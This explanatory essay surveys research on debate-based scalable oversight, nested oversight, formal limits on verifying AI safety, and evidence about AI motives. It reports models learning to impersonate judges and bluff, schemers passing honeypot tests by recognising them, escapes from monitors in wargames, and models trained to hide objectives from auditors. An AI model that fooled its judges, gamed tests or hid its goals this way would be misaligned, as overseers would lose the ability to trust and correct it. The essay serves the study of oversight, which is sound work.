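Debate builds on interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a powerful but untrusted prover. Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and then asks him whether she did. If the balls were the same colour, he could only guess, and his chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 right answers, she can therefore be confident that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference herself.

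*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies this idea to a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. She accepts it only if it passes a set of checks, each with a known maximum chance of letting a false claim through.

Adding a second prover who argues against the first lets the judge settle much harder questions. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time. On its own, H can answer the questions in P. If one AI supplies a certificate, H can settle the questions in NP. If Alice makes a statement x about a question q, and Bob may make any reply y, Alice can win when

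∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that she has some statement for which H decides in her favour whatever Bob says. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect debaters can lead H to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include counting the primes in an enormous range and working out who would win a perfectly played game of Go with a limit on turns.

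Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy. The theorem requires debaters with unlimited computing power who always make the best move, and a judge who never misjudges the final step. Training also has to find something close to the best play. The two debaters must remain opponents, because they could deceive the judge if they cooperated.

The method depends above all on the claim that, in the game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that experiments are needed to find out whether this is true in a particular setting. It is true in the prime-counting game if Bob can count primes himself, because he then always knows which half is wrong.

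### When nobody can find the flaw

Bob may know that Alice's argument is wrong without knowing where. Suppose she claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is really the product of two 300-digit primes. A quick test shows both debaters that it isn't prime. But Alice divides the possible smaller factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Exactly one of her ten claims is false. To find out which, Bob would have to factor the number, which isn't practical. If he guesses, he will probably pick a range where Alice is right, and he will lose. (The judge could run the quick test herself here. The example stands for questions where she has no such test.)

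This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues note arose naturally in earlier experiments. An earlier paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), introduced a method that doesn't require an honest debater with exponentially more computing power than is practical. The method avoids obfuscation, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form people can judge, instead of going straight to the disputed step.

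In the 2025 paper's solution, prover-estimator debate, Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice still breaks her argument into smaller claims, but Bob only estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice must then choose a claim where she thinks his estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If she gets the direction right, her reward depends on the size of his error.

With the 600-digit number, Bob can give each range a 10% chance of containing a factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably choose a range that doesn't contain one, where Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she splits that range into ten and tries again, he will be off by about one point. She gains very little, and Bob's opening estimate that the number isn't prime already counts against her. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find estimates good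 enough for this without using much more computing power than Alice. How much more he needs depends on how many claims she makes at once, since each extra claim multiplies the main part of the computation by about eight.

But Bob can now also defeat some correct arguments by casting a little doubt on every part. An honest Alice therefore needs an argument that survives small doubts. The exact condition, called ρ-stability, is that if each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρ × ε of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. A critic would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to change that conclusion, so ρ is 4. A proof with 1,000 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 1,000, so a doubt of 0.1% about each step could be enough to defeat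 it.

Only the usefulness of the method depends on stability. An honest Bob can beat a dishonest Alice on average even when her argument is unstable. The judge therefore loses some correct answers to avoid accepting false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this tradeoff is right for human judgement, because people should distrust an argument that depends on the exact combination of many imprecise claims. Their first version defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three researchers, now co-authors, found and fixed it.

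### Do people judge better after a debate?

In the first experiment, in 2018, the judge was a program that recognised handwritten digits. When competing agents chose six pixels to show it, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Two later papers used language models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Judges did better with a debate than with consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer, and stronger consultants made judges less accurate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found smaller and less consistent benefits when the debaters had no hidden text to quote from. It attributed 11 of the 12 failures it analyzed on a logic task to the judge's own faulty reasoning, although the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw.

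The newest evidence on human judges is moderately encouraging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments, with 507 people in total, on little-known developments in science and technology. The judges chose between two statements, read a debate written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

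The judges started below 50% partly because Carro and colleagues designed the experiment so that about half of them would begin with a false belief about the topic. Debate corrected many of these judges, but accuracy after debate was 57.6%, only slightly better than chance. Combining several people's weighted votes raised it further, to 65.3%. The researchers also asked some judges about a related question that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy on that question rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

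Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether style can outweigh the substance of an argument. Each of 369 people judged one debate about a detective story, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy, or an early claim meant to influence how people judged everything after it. The tricks were divided between true and false accusations, and they moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them (the plausible range is 2.9 to 14.2).

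Liu and colleagues found that debaters can gain votes without having a better case, and training a model to win votes would reward it for doing this. But they kept only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. The study also doesn't show that lying is as easy as refuting a lie.

### AI judges, and debaters trained to win

People can't judge millions of training debates, so a weaker AI would probably have to judge most of them. This works less reliably than using human judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, one AI judge's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, but another's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, and most AI judges showed no gain comparable to people's.

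Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. They tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models on programming problems and visual puzzles. The stronger model wrote an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Compared with consultancy, the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points in three pairs and made no clear difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

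Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. If their finding holds, the overseer must still be able to check the critic's main claim. When the overseer can't, a more cooperative format may help. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their differences step by step. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3% but made stronger judges' results slightly worse.

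None of these studies trained the debaters on the judge's verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind did so in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They rewarded a model for maths solutions that a weaker AI judge accepted. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In another, the judge also read an argument that the solution was wrong, written by a second copy of the model.

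Without the critic, the model learned to fool the judge. For example, it wrote comments in the judge's voice, and by 30% of the way through training it was impersonating the judge or the critic in about 90% of its solutions. Its accuracy fell despite rising rewards. With the critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model trained with an answer key. That accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic matters more than the higher peak, because people without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

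The critic also learned to cheat. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues limited its replies to 150 words or fewer. When they weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations and bluffed, and the judge often believed it. The judge became more reliable again when the solver could reply. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

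One of their side experiments bears directly on the claim that lies are harder to defend. They rewarded a critic for persuading the judge of the truth, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic had learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones in a separate test, but it improved only slowly at convincing the weak judge.

### As the gap widens

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how well oversight works as the capability gap changes. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or resist a usually more capable opponent. They measured ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player with a 400-point lead wins about ten games in eleven. Each model had one rating for general ability, based on a public site where people compare chatbots' answers, and separate ratings for its skill as an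 overseer and as an opponent in each game.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success with a 400-point gap in general ability | What happened as models became more capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers find the secret killer among them | 13.5% | Both sides improved, villagers faster |
| Debate | A judge picks the debater who is right | 51.7% | Judges improved, debaters barely changed |
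| Backdoor Code | An inspector finds malicious code hidden in a program | 10.0% | Attackers improved faster than inspectors |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% | Monitors improved, escapers barely changed |

At this capability gap, debate gave the judge almost no help. Its score looks far better than the others because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. More encouragingly, judges became more accurate as their capability increased, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge.

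These percentages already assume the best use of a chain of overseers, which Engels and colleagues call nested oversight. People use a model they trust to oversee a slightly stronger one. If that works, the stronger model oversees the next, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

Small steps are safer, but there are more of them. Suppose an overseer beats an equally capable opponent ten times in eleven, skill in the game rises point for point with general ability, and the final system is 800 points above the first trusted one. The formula gives these results:

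- One leap of 800 points succeeds 9% of the time.
- Two steps of 400 succeed 25% of the time.
- Four steps of 200 succeed 33% of the time.
- Eight steps of 100 succeed 27% of the time.

Four steps are much better than one, but a one-in-three chance of success would be a poor basis for trusting a superintelligence. If the opponent has the advantage at equal ability, extra steps don't help.

The four games are much simpler than real oversight. The researchers told the models to deceive, and the hidden code was often obvious to people. Future methods might have much better odds at each step. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, which may overstate the chance of success, because an overseer that people wrongly trust could approve a successor with the same fault.

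### Who checks the helpers?

Using several helpers instead of one would seem to solve this, as long as they don't all make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that they often do. Their measure of similarity extends a simpler one,

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 82% of questions and both be wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 94%, k is about 0.67 and both are wrong on 7%. A critic with unrelated mistakes would share only one in ten of the other model's errors. This one shares seven in ten, and it can hardly point out an error that it would have made itself.

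Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges favour models that resemble them. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51%, against 41% for the smaller Qwen model). All nine judges showed this preference after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. They also report that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so the problem may be worst for the systems that people most need help judging.

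Juries of AI judges have the same weakness. *SLMJury* (2026) tested ten juries of three small models. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points better than the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. Helpers built in very different ways might do better. But in most debate research both debaters are copies of one model, so they may both miss the same flaw, and then the judge won't hear about it.

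### What a correct verdict leaves open

These methods are still mostly confined to research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production. Even if one worked perfectly, the judge would learn only whether an answer was correct, not why the AI gave it.

Kenton and colleagues instructed some models to give wrong answers, then trained them as usual, rewarding solutions the judge accepted. The models learned to ignore the instruction because solving the problem was an easier way to earn rewards. By the end of training, they behaved just like models that had never received it. Although an instruction isn't a motive, a schemer like those in Cotra's story could also give correct answers for as long as they earned rewards.

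An overseer could make motives the subject of the debate, with Bob arguing that Alice is scheming and Alice denying it. The debate would then have to narrow to some fact about Alice that the judge could check. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin is never shown. A debate about Alice's motives has the same problem unless someone can produce evidence of her real goals.

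## Can an AI's good motives be proved?

The best evidence of Alice's real goals would be a proof. Lean can check proofs that few people could follow, so an AI that could prove its motives were good might satisfy even a much weaker overseer. But a proof of good motives would have to cover far more than a proof that one answer is correct.

### A claim about every situation

An AI with good motives would try to serve people both during a test and when it could take over a power station unnoticed. The claim that an AI would betray people is true if it would do so in even one situation, so the claim that it wouldn't must hold in every situation.

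Testing can cover only a tiny share of these situations. Even an AI that accepted only 1,000-word messages, written with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, could receive about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different ones. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) observes that alignment research has to show that there are things nobody can make a system do, while most AI research tries to show what a system can do. The 0.1% of cases that a system fails on a safety test are therefore more informative than its score of 99.9%.

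The friend with the list of 40 whole numbers faces the same difficulty if he claims that none of the 1.1 trillion subsets adds up to 1,000,000. One subset with that sum would refute the claim, but he may have no short proof that it is true.

His claim belongs to coNP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "no" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Here the question is whether every subset misses the target, so a subset that hits it is a certificate for "no". Most computer scientists think that some problems in coNP have no short certificates for "yes", but nobody has proved it. A fast method for any of the hardest problems in the class, called coNP-complete, would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

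Some lists are easy to check, though. If all 40 numbers are multiples of 3, the sum of any subset is too. Since 1,000,000 is not a multiple of 3, none of the 1.1 trillion subsets can add up to it.

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) claims that verifying an AI's safety is coNP-complete, even if people tolerate a small amount of error. The claim covers systems flexible enough to produce any pattern of yes-or-no answers on a finite set of inputs, and Yao assumes that this set grows as AI becomes more capable. A system counts as safe only if no input would lead it to cause a catastrophe. The paper is a preprint posted without peer review, and in June 2025 a check in Lean of its main theorems was still in progress.

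Better-established results about neural networks point to the same conclusion. Many networks are built from units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Each unit is in effect on or off, so 40 units can have up to 2⁴⁰ on-off patterns, as many as the list has subsets. Großmann cites a proof that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems in NP.

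Yao goes further and calls safe machine learning a logical contradiction. Developers use machine learning because they can't write down every rule for good behaviour, but Yao argues that they would need all those rules to choose the training examples. The same reasoning would imply that networks can't learn to recognise cats, because nobody can write down every rule for that either. Yet networks do learn from examples to recognise cats they have never seen. Yao's argument supports a weaker conclusion, that examples can't guarantee good behaviour in every new case.

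Yao also argues that safe systems take up zero volume in the space of possible systems, so finding one is like hitting an infinitely thin target. But a process can reach a target with zero volume, as a marble in a bowl does when it comes to rest at the lowest point. Whether training can find a safe system depends on where training leads, which can't be determined from volume alone.

### Rice's theorem

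Some questions about programs, such as the halting problem, have no general method of solution, however long anyone waits. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that this is true of nearly every question about what programs do. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

The proof shows that a perfect safety inspector could solve the halting problem. Suppose the inspector could correctly tell whether any given program was safe. To find out whether a program T halts, someone could write a new program that runs T and, if T finishes, deletes a hospital's patient records. The new program does harm only if T halts, so the inspector could settle whether T halts by checking whether the new program is safe. No procedure can settle that for every T, so the inspector can't exist.

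This assumes that a program that does nothing is safe, which isn't true of a pacemaker. In that case, the new program runs T and then works as a pacemaker should, so it is safe exactly when T halts. The rest of the argument is the same.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2021. They assume that a superintelligence would include every program that a general-purpose computer could run, with input as complex as the state of the world. To be certain of containing it, people would have to simulate it, which the theory of computation shows to be infeasible. Großmann summarises the result as showing that, for sufficiently expressive systems, no procedure can always decide whether an action will cause harm.

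Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026). They argue that any AI powerful enough will be unpredictable, based on the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system able to express basic arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove.

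A program can be unpredictable in one respect and completely predictable in another. For example, a ten-line program could search for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. Nobody knows whether this program would ever stop, but anyone who reads its code can see that it will never send an email.

Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. Without outside input, a program with limited memory must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself forever. Someone could in principle watch until one of these happened. But just 300 bits of memory can be in about 2 × 10⁹⁰ different states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. With real AI systems, the obstacle is how long a complete check would take.

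### What a certificate would have to do

*On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, argues that a method of certifying that an AI is aligned can have any two of three desirable properties, but not all three. The first is soundness, which means the method never certifies a misaligned system. The second is generality, which means it covers every possible input and certifies every aligned system. The third is tractability, which means it finishes in polynomial time.

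The strength of this result depends on the type of system. For a feedforward network, which passes information once from input to output, a sound and general check is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. It could still be quick if P equals NP, though few experts expect that. For a system that could run any program, Rice's theorem rules out a sound and general check even if P equals NP.

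People can give up whichever property they need least. An exact method may be practical for a small component, such as the controller of a single machine, even if it would take far too long on a large model. A quick method can be sound if it covers only a limited range of inputs. Agarwal puts today's safety scores and tests in a third group, which are quick and apply to any model but sometimes pass a bad one.

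Tests can still support a claim about how likely an AI is to fail. If it passes all 3,000 tests drawn at random from the situations it will meet, a statistician can be 95% confident that it would fail in fewer than about 0.1% of those situations. That allows up to about 1,000 failures in a million uses. The calculation also assumes that the AI behaves the same way during and after testing, which a schemer would not do.

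Agarwal illustrates the limits of a quick, sound method with a tiny network that has two inputs and 32 hidden units. The network was trained to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. The method certified this for squares covering up to 49% of that region, but was inconclusive for squares covering 64% or more. For the whole region, it could guarantee only an output of at least 0.0002.

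This result mainly shows the weakness of one quick method, though Agarwal presents it as confirmation of the theory. Each of the network's 32 hidden units switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. Within each piece the output follows a simple formula, so a computer could check every piece exactly in a moment. Exact checking becomes impractical only in much larger networks, where the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

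### Systems that rewrite themselves

A certificate that an AI has good motives may no longer be valid once the AI has changed its own code. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a June 2026 preprint by Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita of Jaume I University in Spain, examines both fixed systems and systems that modify themselves.

He reaches much the same conclusion as Agarwal for a fixed system that could run any program, that no check can be infallible, complete and fast. He argues that limiting the system to finite machines doesn't help. People could in principle check one finite machine by going through all its states, though this might take impossibly long. But no procedure can always certify that a property holds on every finite machine, and an AI that redesigns itself might end up on any of them.

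In his main result about self-modification, Gumbau Mezquita treats an update as a rule for turning one program into another. He proves that, under certain technical conditions, if an update makes at least some safe programs unsafe, no procedure can decide for every program whether the update will change its status as safe or unsafe. He concludes that even someone who knows an AI is safe today can't in general work out whether it will be safe after its next update. A safety certificate could remain valid only for an AI whose behaviour had stopped changing.

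That conclusion doesn't follow for every update the theorem covers, as his example shows. In it, a program has the desired property if it gives an answer to every input, and the update makes it answer only the input 0. The theorem applies because no procedure can always tell whether the program had the property before the update. But someone who knows that it did can predict that it will lose the property, since no program has it after this update.

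Other updates do support his conclusion. Suppose a program is safe if it answers "yes" to question 1, and the update makes it answer question 1 as it used to answer question 2. Knowing that the program is safe before the update doesn't help predict whether it will be safe afterward. No procedure can make that prediction for every program, although people might manage it for a particular one. Gumbau Mezquita says that his results don't imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

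His point about timing is simpler and applies more widely. Checking takes time, so an AI that uses each update immediately will be running code that nobody has finished checking. Developers can avoid this by making the AI wait for the result, as long as they can tolerate the delay.

### Who checks the checker?

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that using one AI to supervise another can't solve the problem. In his proof that a weaker supervisor has a blind spot, the supervisor checks the AI's behaviour in a fixed set of situations, and an update changes that behaviour only in a situation outside the set.

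A supervisor powerful enough to avoid the blind spot would itself be a general AI. Someone would have to check that it still supervised properly after each of its own updates, and that checker would need checking too. However many supervisors people add, nobody has certified the last one. He concludes that even with debate and similar methods, supervisors will either see too little or be impossible to certify.

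But supervisors can reason about an AI's code as well as test its behaviour in a sample of situations. This reasoning can cover situations nobody has tested, just as the observation about multiples of 3 covers 1.1 trillion subsets without anyone checking any of them.

If an AI could give a formal proof that it is safe, the chain of supervisors could also end with a simple checker like Lean, which doesn't rewrite itself between proofs. Gumbau Mezquita's argument is much stronger when no such proof exists and the only way to judge one AI is to ask another for its opinion.

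### Would a more capable overseer do better?

Rice's theorem applies to a superintelligent overseer as much as to a human one, because no algorithm can decide the halting problem. The proof does not depend on the capability gap. A student can write a ten-line program that the best mathematicians cannot prove either halts or runs forever, even though they are much better at mathematics than the student.

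Most of the other results don't depend on the gap either. The difficulty in Yao's model grows with the AI's own flexibility, whoever is checking it. Gumbau Mezquita's blind spot is an exception, because it depends on how much the overseer can observe. A more capable overseer could check more cases and find more proofs, but would still have no method that always worked.

The theorems would therefore hold even if people and AI systems were equally capable. Parents can't prove that a babysitter means well, but they leave her with their children because of what they know about her.

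It also doesn't follow that any particular AI is impossible to verify, because an overseer has to judge only that AI, not every possible one. Großmann accepts this but replies that worst-case results are the right standard for a general guarantee, which has to hold in rare and difficult cases too.

His reply is stronger if someone has deliberately made a case difficult. Großmann also cites cryptographic results showing that a model can have harmful behaviour that no efficient filter would detect. An overseer who suspected this could still refuse to use any system that didn't come with a proof, but would then reject many good ones.

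### Why Rice's theorem can't support the motive claim

These results don't show that a safe superintelligence is impossible, though people sometimes cite them as if they did. Rice's theorem can't show that, because it applies only to properties that some programs have and others lack. If no program were safe, checking would be trivial, because an inspector could reject every program and always be right.

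The same is true of motives. If the motive claim were true, a check that always answered "no" would be right about every very capable mind. So anyone who uses a theorem of this kind to argue that such minds are hard to tell apart is assuming that the motive claim is false.

### Motives and behaviour

Rice's theorem is about what programs do. It doesn't cover facts about their code, such as whether a program has fewer than 100 lines, which a computer can easily check. Gumbau Mezquita thinks this exception doesn't help prove an AI safe, since safety concerns what a system does rather than its source code.

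But a motive depends at least partly on what happens inside a system. A devoted nurse and a con man who hopes to inherit a patient's house may treat that patient identically for years. Some researchers who study the insides of neural networks hope to define good motives as a feature of an AI's internal workings. If they could, Rice's theorem wouldn't stop them from checking for that feature.

An internal check that always gives an answer must fail some systems that would behave well in every situation or pass some that wouldn't. A check that made neither mistake would decide a question about behaviour for every program, which Rice proved impossible.

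Failing some good systems usually does less harm than passing bad ones, and programmers already accept this tradeoff. In languages with strict rules, the software that prepares a program to run rejects some programs that would have worked perfectly. In return, programmers know that any program it accepts is free of certain kinds of error.

A check for motives alone could avoid this limit, because good motives don't guarantee good behaviour. But researchers would have to say exactly what a good motive looks like inside a neural network, and show that the feature they found is the one that would guide the AI in untested situations.

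The first version of Agarwal's paper included an argument that internal structure can't be worked out from behaviour. Swapping two units in a network, along with their connections, changes the internal pattern but not any output. That is true, but the swap only changes the units' positions, and it is hard to see how that could change the network's motives. The revised paper relies on two other barriers.

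In a more worrying example from the paper, two systems might agree on every test even though one pursues the intended goal and the other pursues a reward that happened to match it during training. Unlike in the swapped-units example, these two systems could act very differently once circumstances changed.

### Building an AI that people can check

The friend with the list of numbers couldn't choose what was on it. Someone who wanted a list that could never add up to 1,000,000 could use only multiples of 3. The proof would be easy, because multiples of 3 always add up to a multiple of 3, and 1,000,000 isn't one. Developers could similarly try to design an AI whose safety is easy to prove, instead of training one and then looking for a proof.

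In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Scientific Reports*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. But they argue that developers could build whole systems from a finite set of operations that they have proved to be aligned. They would also require the AI to always finish its work in a limited time.

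Gumbau Mezquita replies that making an AI finite doesn't make it practical to verify. That is a good objection to building any finite system and checking it later, but Melo and colleagues mainly suggest proving the parts safe before putting them together. Their method needs a property that still holds once the parts are combined. If every operation in a bank's software leaves an account balance at zero or above, any sequence of them will too. But two medicines can each be safe alone and dangerous together.

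Gumbau Mezquita describes other designs and their drawbacks. In shielding, a simple monitor blocks any action that breaks its rules, so the AI can do only what those rules can describe. With proof-carrying code, the AI has to attach a proof of safety to each action, so it can't take a safe action if the proof is too long. Developers could also stop the AI from planning more than a few steps ahead, but it would then miss the long-term effects of its actions.

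Großmann discusses an approach called Guaranteed Safe AI, which combines a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks whether the AI will meet the specification. The result is a quantitative guarantee. Großmann objects that the guarantee depends on the specification and the world model, and either could be wrong.

He gives the example of an AI that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. The work seems harmless, but a pathogen that nobody has noticed relies on very similar binding, so the same knowledge could help someone make a weapon. If the world model left out the pathogen, a verifier could approve the project without any error in its reasoning.

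The specification may be harder still, because people would have to agree on it. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, a peer-reviewed conference paper, studies how much information people and AI systems must exchange before their judgements roughly match. With N participants, M objectives and an allowed difference of ε, the amount in the worst case grows at least in proportion to

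M × N² × log(1/ε).

Going from 10 participants to 100 multiplies this minimum by 100, and unlimited computing power wouldn't reduce it. Nayebi concludes that people should give AI a short list of values they can agree on, instead of trying to include every human value. The result is about reaching agreement and doesn't show whether anyone could then check that an AI shared those values.

Useful specifications are often narrow. A hospital could require that its AI never prescribe an adult more than four grams of paracetamol a day, and a simple monitor could enforce the limit even if the AI were a schemer. This would prevent one kind of overdose, but an AI that wanted to harm a patient could stay within the limit and withhold an antibiotic. Ruling that out would require a specification of what it means to care for the patient, and Agarwal argues that nobody has a formal definition of alignment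 that could serve this purpose.

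## What evidence can people gather about an AI's motives?

Without a proof, overseers have to weigh evidence about an AI's motives. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) borrow three questions from detective work: does the AI have the means to cause harm, a motive for doing so, and an opportunity to do it undetected? A developer that can show the AI lacks at least one of these has a case that the AI is safe.

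They expect arguments about means to fail first, because models keep becoming more capable. Access controls and monitoring can limit an AI's opportunities, but a powerful AI in wide use would probably find some anyway. They think arguments about motive will probably become the most important in the long run. But most evidence about motives gets weaker as AI systems become more capable.

### Watching what an AI does

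In a honeypot test, researchers give an AI what looks like an unwatched chance to act against its developers. For example, an AI that manages a hospital's accounts might find a password that would let it move money without leaving a record. People learn something important if it takes the money, but they learn less if it doesn't, because it could have several motives for leaving the money alone. It might care about the patients, suspect a trap, be following a rule against using other people's passwords, or be waiting for a chance to gain more.

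More tests can rule out some of these explanations, but any finite set of results fits more than one motive, just as the numbers 2, 4, 8 fit more than one rule. If the rule is doubling, the next number is 16. The formula n² − n + 2 also gives 2, 4 and 8 when n is 1, 2 and 3, but it gives 14 next. The fourth number would decide between these two rules, but other formulas would fit all four.

People can judge one another's motives from limited evidence because they favour simple explanations. If someone has done a thousand kind things, the simplest explanation is usually that they are kind. This reasoning is much less reliable if the person knew that someone was watching and had a lot to gain from seeming kind.

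### When the AI knows it is a test

AI models can often tell when someone is testing them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The main measure was the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors.

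These scores probably overstate what models notice in practice, because the researchers asked them directly. A model may also notice a test without acting on that knowledge. On the other hand, the researchers couldn't rule out that a model had recognised a test and pretended otherwise.

Models also mention tests without anyone asking. Li and colleagues cite the testing organisation Apollo Research, which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming. They also cite Anthropic's report that such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model because the model spoke of being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

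People can learn less from a model passing a test if the model recognised that it was a test. Recognising a test isn't a sign of bad motives, since a conscientious employee may well recognise the fake phishing emails that her company sends to test its staff. Evaluation awareness can even make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation may do things it wouldn't do if it thought someone could get hurt.

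Suppose a scheming AI recognises 80% of honeypots and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in half of the rest. It has a 90% chance of passing each test, but only a 12% chance of passing 20 independent tests. A more capable schemer that recognised 99% of honeypots, and also misbehaved in half of the rest, would have a 90% chance of passing all 20. Researchers would need about 420 tests to have the same 88% chance of catching it that 20 tests gave them with the first AI.

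Researchers can respond by making their tests more realistic. They have also altered the internal activity linked to evaluation awareness in some models, and Li and colleagues report that this changed the models' behaviour in ways that matter for safety. This method can show how a model acts when it is less aware of a test, but researchers must first find the right activity to alter.

### Searching for a planted motive

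An auditor can investigate anything that looks odd, instead of working through a fixed set of tests. But to find out whether audits work, researchers need an AI with a motive they already know about.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues that tested whether people could find a language model's hidden objective. One team trained the model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and to keep this objective secret. Four other teams, who didn't know the objective, then investigated the model. Between them, they examined its behaviour, internal workings and training data. Three teams found the objective, relying heavily on the training data. The fourth had no access to that data and failed. This is encouraging for developers, who have their own training data, but less so for outsiders.

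In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI auditor instead of human teams so that they could repeat the exercise many times. They made 56 versions of a Llama model, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. Some versions subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy. Others gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

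The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best extra tool used another AI model to write many varied passages for the target to continue, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. A tool that altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%. The altered models often reported faults they didn't have, which misled the auditor.

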